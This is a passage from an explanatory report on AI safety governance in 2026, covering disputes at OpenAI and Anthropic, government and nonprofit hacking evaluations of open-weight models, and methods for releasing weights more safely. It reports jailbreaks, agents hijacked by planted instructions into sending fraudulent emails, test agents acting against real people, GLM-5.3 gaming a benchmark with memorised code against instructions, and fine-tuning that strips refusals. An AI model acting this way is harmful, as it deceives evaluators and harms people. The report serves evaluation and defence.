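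OpenAI, however, said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but did not explain how.

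The three asked OpenAI to preserve the ability to monitor its models, to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz sides with the researchers but points out that a company would express support for such requests whether or not it was sincere. He also accepts that OpenAI may have had good reasons that it could not easily publish.

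The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI's history makes people suspicious, but earlier disputes do not show what these three did with confidential information. In 2024 the company reportedly dismissed two other safety researchers over alleged leaks, and Jan Leike, who co-led its work on controlling highly capable AI, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight departures that year by people known for their concerns about safety.

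On either account, the case shows a weakness in outside evaluation, which is that it depends on the cooperation of the company's own employees. METR published a report that was unwelcome publicity for OpenAI, which is decent evidence of METR's independence, but its investigators needed OpenAI employees to answer their questions. If people at OpenAI now think they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly to an evaluator, the next investigators will learn less, even if they are just as independent. Open weights would solve only part of this problem, because finding out what a company's agents did on its own computers requires internal records and people who can explain them.

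### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and dozens of prominent people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It alleges that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", has weakened its safety pledges, and lobbies for rules that suit it. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". By 24 November, the statement had more than 1,000 signatures.

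The accusation about pledges is the easiest to check. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing risks as its models improve, and removed a commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company also told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. This supports the claim that Anthropic promotes as an advantage something it describes elsewhere as a danger.

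The Center for AI Safety's accusation that Anthropic lobbied to weaken bills in California and New York is more debatable. Anthropic did ask for many of the amendments that softened California's SB 1047, which the Center's own lobbying arm had sponsored. One can see that as weakening the bill or as helping to make it acceptable.

The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to the statement. Amodei had answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode in the autumn by listing decisions that had lost the company money or political favour, including its support for SB 53, strict filters on biological questions, a delay in releasing its Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz agrees that these were sacrifices but thinks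 that circumstances forced some of them on the company. The list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety before profit, but it does not answer the complaint that the company is hurrying towards the technology it fears most.

The statement is some sign of independence, because the Center for AI Safety attacked Anthropic, whose founders may soon be among the field's largest donors, and the heads of MIRI and the Future of Life Institute signed too. But the Future of Life Institute can risk offending donors, and some signatories had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, which Hendrycks has advised on safety.

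Supporters of rapid AI development also signed, including Guillaume Verdon, who started a movement to speed it up. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile commentary, replied that the safety groups were themselves seeking power over AI, and cited MIRI's proposal to put all AI chips in declared, monitored facilities. Such a rule would give governments far more control than any law on releasing weights. Another signatory, Thomas Wolf, also seems unlikely to support it, since he co-founded Hugging Face. The statement avoids that disagreement by not mentioning open release.

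## Government institutes and nonprofits test open models

The British and American governments each launched an institute to test advanced AI around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Both institutes now test open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones, and publish comparisons with the best closed models.

### From Bletchley to an international network

The British government set up a taskforce on frontier models in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, announced an American institute at the summit. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

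At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in a network. Its members had very different budgets, according to CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a think tank's survey from 2024:

| Body | Funding as of 2024 |
|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | More than £100 million at first, and yearly funding at the 2024/25 level until 2030 |
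| US AI Safety Institute | $10 million for 2024/25, with Congress deciding each year |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million in set-up funding |
| Canadian institute | 50 million Canadian dollars over five years |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | About $37 million in set-up funding, granted in 2022 |

The British institute hired quickly, and some AI companies told CFG they worked with the institute because it did the best work. The EU AI Office had no head of AI safety more than 100 days after its launch, but it was the only member of the network that could enforce a law.

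In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the same initials. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

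CAISI is the AI industry's main contact in the federal government. It also compares American AI with that of "adversary" countries, tracks the adoption of foreign models, and looks for security flaws and foreign influence in them. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 required it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Chinese developers usually publish their weights, so CAISI became a regular tester of open-weight models under an administration that supports open release.

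AISI had studied more than 30 leading systems by late 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and a count of the field that year put its technical staff at 50. CAISI has been less stable. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science, would run it. The Commerce Department had reportedly chosen Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, but reversed the decision while he was starting the job.

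The network also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI reported in July 2026 that the network had met in Seoul to continue working on common testing methods.

### Consent and computing power

AISI and CAISI cannot force a company to hand over a closed model. Developers choose whether to let them test models before release, and can ignore the results. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI was unable to test the final version properly, so the public had no independent confirmation that the fix worked.

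Testers can start work on an open-weight model as soon as they download it. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese developer Z.ai, from Hugging Face and ran them on servers it rented. It sent nothing to Z.ai's service, so Z.ai could not see the questions or change the model during the tests. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its copy worked properly.

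Anyone may test an open model, but some people can't afford the hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

Cooperation from the developers of closed models matters even in tests of open models, because testers want to compare the two. To measure what the leading American models could do, CAISI ran them with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. An outsider using the public service would partly be measuring what the filters block.

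Testing can also do harm. In July 2026 AISI found that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations, as it disclosed in *Incident Report*.

### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

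CAISI also tested the models' safeguards. When it used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow harmful instructions planted in the material they were working on. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and ran malicious software.

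The hijacking result matters to businesses choosing a model, because their own data is at stake. The jailbreak result is weak evidence about the danger of publishing weights, since someone with the weights can train the refusals away. The comparison of hacking ability is the most relevant to marginal risk, and in September 2025 it was fairly reassuring.

The announcement was also political. Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST said one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* pointed out that this comparison used only GPT-5-mini, a relatively small OpenAI model. CAISI had a decent reason to choose it, since the two models performed about equally well, but the result does not show that American models are generally cheaper.

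Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its results five weeks later. CAISI judged the model the most capable from China at the time of release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It used two hacking tests, both scored as percentages. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web software, and Cybench consists of exercises from hacking competitions.

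| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Open | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |

K2 Thinking scored no higher than V3.1 on Cybench but almost 14 points higher on CVE-Bench, so "modest" describes these numbers only roughly. The best open model on Cybench was American. A month after its release, K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads as gpt-oss had a month after its own.

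CAISI checked K2 Thinking for censorship in four languages. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was tested in Chinese, compared with 7% of them in English.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at that point. It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

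To reach such judgements, CAISI has to combine many tests, some of which a given model may never have taken. It borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. Every model gets an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then plots the abilities on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of completing a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance.

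Results on individual tests were more varied. In mathematics, GLM-5.2 was almost level with the best closed models. In science it was somewhat behind, scoring 74.5 on a set of olympiad problems on which Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.0. In software engineering, Z.ai had placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. The PortBench result is better evidence than scores on public tests, because developers cannot prepare a model for questions they have never seen.

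CAISI's findings on safeguards depended heavily on how it asked. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a piece of software, without saying why, the model never refused, so an attacker can avoid refusals by leaving out the purpose.

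The French nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible harmful uses, The Next Web reported. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, though the hacking comparison with Opus must be incomplete. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

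Neither assessment covers the worst case. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals intact, not an abliterated copy (one modified to remove them), so its results show only how easily somebody can misuse the model through prompts.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together in the meantime and published their results on 23 July, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two tests, a simulated network attack and ExploitBench, and the table gives two results from each:

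| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | Not stated | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| Score on ExploitBench | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 ExploitBench tasks | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |

The simulated attack, called "The Last Ones", takes place in an imitation company network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to work its way through it. Each attempt ends after 100 million tokens.

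ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then builds the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for stages such as crashing the program or reading memory that should be off limits. K3 never reached the last stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

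K3 was therefore the best open model at hacking so far, but well short of the leading models. The single completed attack showed that it could break into "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if told to and given initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to break in.

AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary and listed several limits. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, they ran only some of their tests and estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network has no defenders, does not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and contains a route its designers put there on purpose, so real companies may be harder to attack. As TechInformed noted, later steps also take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 of 32 has done less than 17/32 of the work.

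Small differences between scores also deserve some caution. In its report on GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored that model at 21.4 on ExploitBench instead of 24. The 2.6-point difference is almost a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, soon overtook K3. In September CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date, about four months behind the American leaders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but none of them worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in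 controlled tests, researchers say*. Independent tests are particularly useful because Anthropic competes with Z.ai.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 hacking scenarios modelled on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

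Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. When it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software, the model often reconstructed the original code from memory and could find the flaw by comparing the two versions. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly output remembered code even though Irregular had told it not to.

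### How many months behind?

Testers often express the gap between open and closed models as a length of time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains AISI's method. AISI gives an open model a set of hacking tasks, finds the leading closed model that did about equally well, and counts the months between their release dates.

The main set has 70 short tasks, from exercises for people with some technical background to problems that need ten years of experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months.

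For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The lag shrank because the newer open models matched more recent closed ones, even though closed models had improved rapidly up to February 2026. AISI does not say what allowed open developers to speed up. One possible cause is distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. In April 2026, the White House accused China of copying American models this way on an "industrial scale". The evidence for a trend is weak, because the 2026 figure comes from two models and AISI never published the 2025 results in detail.

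Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, measures general ability with an index that combines many tests. In October 2025 it estimated that open models lagged closed ones by three months on average. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the gap had since grown slightly. For hacking, Epoch uses a separate index based on about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds attacks on known flaws. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used that index in October 2026 to compare GLM-5.3 with closed models.

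Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another general index, from the company Artificial Analysis. He counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as an open model to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December he put its lag at 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

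| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 (GLM-5.2) | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 (GLM-5.2) | General | About 6 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 (GLM-5.3) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | General | 3 months |

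CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trails the leading models by less in hacking than in general capability, while Epoch's figures suggest that open models trail by more in hacking. Both may be right, because they tested different models with different questions. A single lag figure for "open models" leaves out these differences between models and tests.

When progress comes in jumps, the measured lag also depends on how the matching closed model is chosen. Suppose an open model released in August is slightly worse than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, and much better than Opus 4.6, from February. Measuring from the first closed model that is at least as good, as Raschka does, would give a lag of four months if Mythos Preview counted, while measuring from the last closed model the open one has overtaken would give six. Raschka's own rule would exclude Mythos Preview because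 the public could not use it.

Public tests probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* examined 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers may train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

But looking only at the lag in ability can also make open models seem less useful to attackers than they are, because it leaves out price. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $85 would pay for about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Repeated attempts help with steps that a model manages occasionally, but not with steps it can never manage.

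### Preparation time for defenders

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. When a closed model first learns to find and exploit serious software flaws, its developer can give trusted defenders access and refuse or monitor everyone else. The defenders can then use the model to find and fix flaws before an open model catches up. After that, attackers can use a similar ability without anyone monitoring them.

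Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the company gave the model to selected organisations instead of selling it to the public, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Less than six months later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with comparable abilities "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. If they are right, defenders had between four and five months before a comparable model arrived. By Epoch's measure, GLM-5.3 had not yet matched Mythos Preview.

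Defenders have less time than the full lag, because they first have to get access and then distribute the repairs. In late April the US agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity reportedly still had no access to Mythos. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Publishing a security fix can help attackers by revealing where the flaw is. In October, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The attacks would have required only one click from a victim.

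Some commentators, including Uren (2026) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, think delay is no longer worth much. Uren's piece appeared in June, the same week that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand called on organisations to prepare for attackers with AI. The call is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that restricting a model is pointless, because organisations that need to prepare benefit from every additional month, and restricted access gave them extra time.

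AISI's four-month figure describes how long open models took to reach a level that closed ones had already passed. AISI warned that it does not predict how soon open models will repeat the large jumps of April 2026, so no one can rely on having four months next time. The count also starts when a closed model becomes publicly known. Its developer may have had it for some time before then, and could give defenders more time to prepare by warning them earlier.

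### Did any test change a release?

CAISI examined DeepSeek's models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 after their developers had published the weights, so its findings came too late to affect those releases. The findings could still influence customers and officials, and the DeepSeek report was clearly meant to do so.

The tests of Kimi K3 had a better chance of influencing its release, because the results came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Moonshot still published the weights, but the tests had given it little reason to hesitate, since they placed K3 far behind the best closed models. AISI and CAISI also had not said what score would justify keeping the weights private, so it is unclear what result could have stopped the release.

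Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while security partners examined the model, then released them under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay was Z.ai's own decision, and no government institute required it.

The clearest case of a government test changing a release involves a closed model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI altered the model's safeguards after AISI broke through them, and then launched it. A developer of an open model has to act on test results before publishing the weights. K3's service launched only 11 days before the deadline for releasing its weights, and AISI and CAISI spent seven of those days producing a partial assessment.

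## Safer ways to release weights

Fine-tuning can remove trained refusals, and nobody can recall published weights. Some safety organisations have therefore worked on how to release weights more safely, as well as on whether to release them. They have tried to build protections into the weights and, because these often fail, to assess before release what a hostile user could do with the model.

In March 2026 Casper and colleagues described 16 unsolved technical problems in making the release of weights safer. They do not expect perfect protection, because someone with enough data and enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. A defence can at best make removing them too much trouble.

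### Training models to resist tampering

In August 2024, researchers including Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety published a method called Tampering Attack Resistance. During training, they repeatedly simulated attempts to remove the model's safeguards and adjusted the weights so that later attempts would be less effective. Other groups worked on "unlearning", extra training intended to remove knowledge of a dangerous subject from a finished model.

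People who designed such defences often reported that their models withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But when other teams later attacked the defences, even the best lasted only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Each step adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples. Models that resisted fine-tuning for longer usually lost some of their general knowledge or fluency.

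One explanation is that designers train and test a defence against the attacks they have thought of. The model may fail against a different kind of attack, or the same kind with different settings. Tse and colleagues warn that the usual tests can make a safeguard look more durable than it is. They also report a more basic problem, that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it.

Some researchers have tried teaching models false information about dangerous procedures, so that a model that does answer will mislead the person asking. But the model may not repeat the false information in new situations, and the errors can spread to related subjects that the developer didn't want to change.

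### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can avoid the problem of forgetting by leaving the subject out of the model's training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data of some of them.

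Their filter first flagged documents with a quick search for telltale terms, then used a slower program to check only those documents. This kept filtering below 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but the filter also removed many harmless documents.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Tse and colleagues now count filtering among the most durable defences available.

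Filtering does not stop a model from using information it is given. A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a text that contained the answer. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can connect it to a search engine, and the developer cannot prevent this. Casper and colleagues think a model that lacks knowledge of a subject might search less well than one that has it, just as a layperson searches less well than an expert, but they knew of no test of this in large models. One unlearning technique helped against supplied information, but fine-tuning undid its effect.

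Running 10,000 steps also costs less than the number suggests. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training text may be the main obstacle, but nobody has established how much of an obstacle it is.

Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or for very narrow scientific topics. OpenAI's researchers found that one form of filtering had little effect on the company's gpt-oss model. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it, so it is hard to say why filtering worked in one case and failed in the other.

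Filtering data for larger models raises further difficulties. The data comes in many languages, and a developer may discover a mistake in the filter only after an expensive training run. No one knows how often a very capable model can work out something dangerous from individually harmless documents.

### Modules that a developer can remove

Filtering takes knowledge away from everybody, including people who develop vaccines. A developer could train one model without virology for the public and another with it for approved laboratories, but each extra version would need its own training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get many versions from one run. Most of the researchers work at AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, and two are at Anthropic.

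Their method, GRAM, adds several small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject, beside a much larger core. The layer adds up the results of whichever parts are switched on:

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input and h_out is its output. E₁ is the core and the other E's are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if its part is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on.

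Training directs each subject into its own module. When the model trains on a virology text, the virology module always learns from it, while the other modules stay off and learn nothing. In the main experiment, the core learned from only about half of such texts. The core always learns from ordinary text, and sometimes a randomly chosen module is also on, so that the core learns to work both with and without an active module. After training, the developer can switch off the virology module, or delete it before publishing the weights.

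Roland and colleagues measured what a model knew about a subject by how well it predicted text on that subject. They scored the model by how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted the text equally well. A score of 0.6 means the model does as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training, and a score of 1 means it has lost nothing.

The researchers first tested GRAM on children's stories, treating four topics as if they were sensitive. When they kept stories about alien encounters and removed stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.99 on the first and 0.61 on the second, while filtering scored 0.99 and 0.65.

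Next they trained models with 800 million parameters on real web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp, a fairly rare programming language, stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again came close to matching filtering. It produced five versions of the model with the computing needed to train one, whereas filtering needed five training runs. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, the same run can in principle supply 2⁴ = 16 versions.

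GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject label. Its average score on removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering. Filtering leaves an unlabelled virology paper in the training data, so the whole model learns from it. With GRAM, a module that already specialises in virology seems to absorb most of the paper's content. This could matter in practice because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly.

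Roland and colleagues suggest that the model still scores 0.60 on the removed subject because much of what helps a small model predict any text is general knowledge of language, which it learns from all its training text. That share shrinks as models grow, and removal worked better in larger models, up to the largest they tried, which had 5 billion parameters.

GRAM was tested less thoroughly against tampering than the models in *Deep Ignorance*. It resisted hostile fine-tuning about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning, but the attack used only about 500,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power would recover some of the missing ability, as with a filtered model. They also trained only one model at each of the largest sizes, and they do not know whether the separation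 would survive the training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

That last gap is serious for hacking. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvement came from later training, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected during that later training. Filtering and GRAM both act on the first stage of training, when a model learns mainly by reading, so it is far from clear that either would have stopped GLM-5.3 from learning to hack through practice. Hacking and defending against it also depend on much the same knowledge, so a model that has lost the ability to hack may also be bad at defending.

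### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer who cannot prevent tampering can at least estimate the harm it could do. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss to run more safety tests. Its researchers trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared them with the best open and closed models.

The altered copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk in both fields. Gpt-oss might let people do slightly more in biology than other open models did, but OpenAI did not think the increase was substantial. The company said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights that August.

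The result was reassuring mainly because other models were already so capable. On one test of practical biology knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models of either kind came within five points of human experts' estimated score. The comparison would do little to reassure someone who thought those earlier releases were a mistake.

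In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote that OpenAI's approach looked sensible but relied on a standard that changes with each new model. They also objected that OpenAI had decided by its own rules and without outside oversight. METR and other outside experts commented on the method but had no power over the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

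OpenAI's test is still the best example of its kind. Casper and colleagues knew of no other open-weight model near the frontier whose developer had reported the results of hostile fine-tuning before release. There is no standard way to run such a test. The outcome depends on the training data, the settings and the type of attack, and trying every combination would cost too much. A developer can therefore show only what its own staff got the model to do, and a better team might get it to do more. David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

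### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026 Tse and colleagues published a procedure for deciding how to release an open model. They adapted it from a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which often assumes that a developer can check its customers' identities, filter their requests or withdraw a model. The new version looks for substitutes wherever open release makes those measures impossible. It applies only to models near the frontier and has six stages:

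1. *Risk identification.* The developer lists the kinds of misuse and accident that open release could make worse. One example of an accident is a flaw in a popular base model that spreads to thousands of products.
2. *Risk thresholds.* The developer decides how much danger would be too much.
3. *Risk analysis.* Before training, the developer estimates how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, a gap that seems to widen as models grow. Before release, it tests altered copies.
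4. *Risk evaluation.* The developer places the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. *Risk mitigation.* The developer concentrates on measures that work before release or that stay with the weights, such as filtered training data.
6. *Risk governance.* The companies that adapt and host the model set up their own controls, because the original developer's rules do not reach them.

The thresholds use the red and yellow lines of the older framework. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that stronger precautions are needed. Hacking, biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and other dangers each have their own lines.

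A developer can openly release a model in the green zone only if the likely modified versions would also be acceptable. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or limit it to vetted researchers or particular uses. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, protection depends entirely on other people's defences.

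Four considerations determine how strict the thresholds should be:

| Dimension | What it covers | How open release changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, under what rules and oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, without monitoring |
| Threat source | The people, mistakes or faults that could cause harm | Everyone from casual users to well-funded groups gets the model at once |
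| Enabling capability | What the model can contribute to a particular kind of harm | The developer must judge what a skilled team could get out of the weights, beyond what the released version does |
| Societal resilience | How well society can resist harm and recover from it | Defenders can use and adapt the model too |

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together create more danger than society can absorb. The first two are usually worse for an open model, so Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should reach the threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The developer of an open model cannot block dangerous questions or ban people who keep asking them, so it has to treat the ability itself as the problem.

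This reasoning is sound, but the framework does not say how much lower the limit should be. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge the four dimensions together instead of setting a test for each, and two honest developers could easily disagree. Resilience is particularly hard to judge because it varies between countries, and the weights can be downloaded in nearly all of them. A model may do serious damage where computer security is poor, even if well-protected banks and hospitals elsewhere can cope with it.

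Greater resilience to misuse can also justify a looser threshold for releasing weights. If a government makes DNA suppliers screen their orders, or if defenders use open models to repair software quickly, a model that was once too dangerous to release may become acceptable. Tse and colleagues add that this works only if the defences improve faster than the models.

### Why loss of control is missing

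The new framework's list of risks leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. Tse and colleagues say they left it out because there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears.

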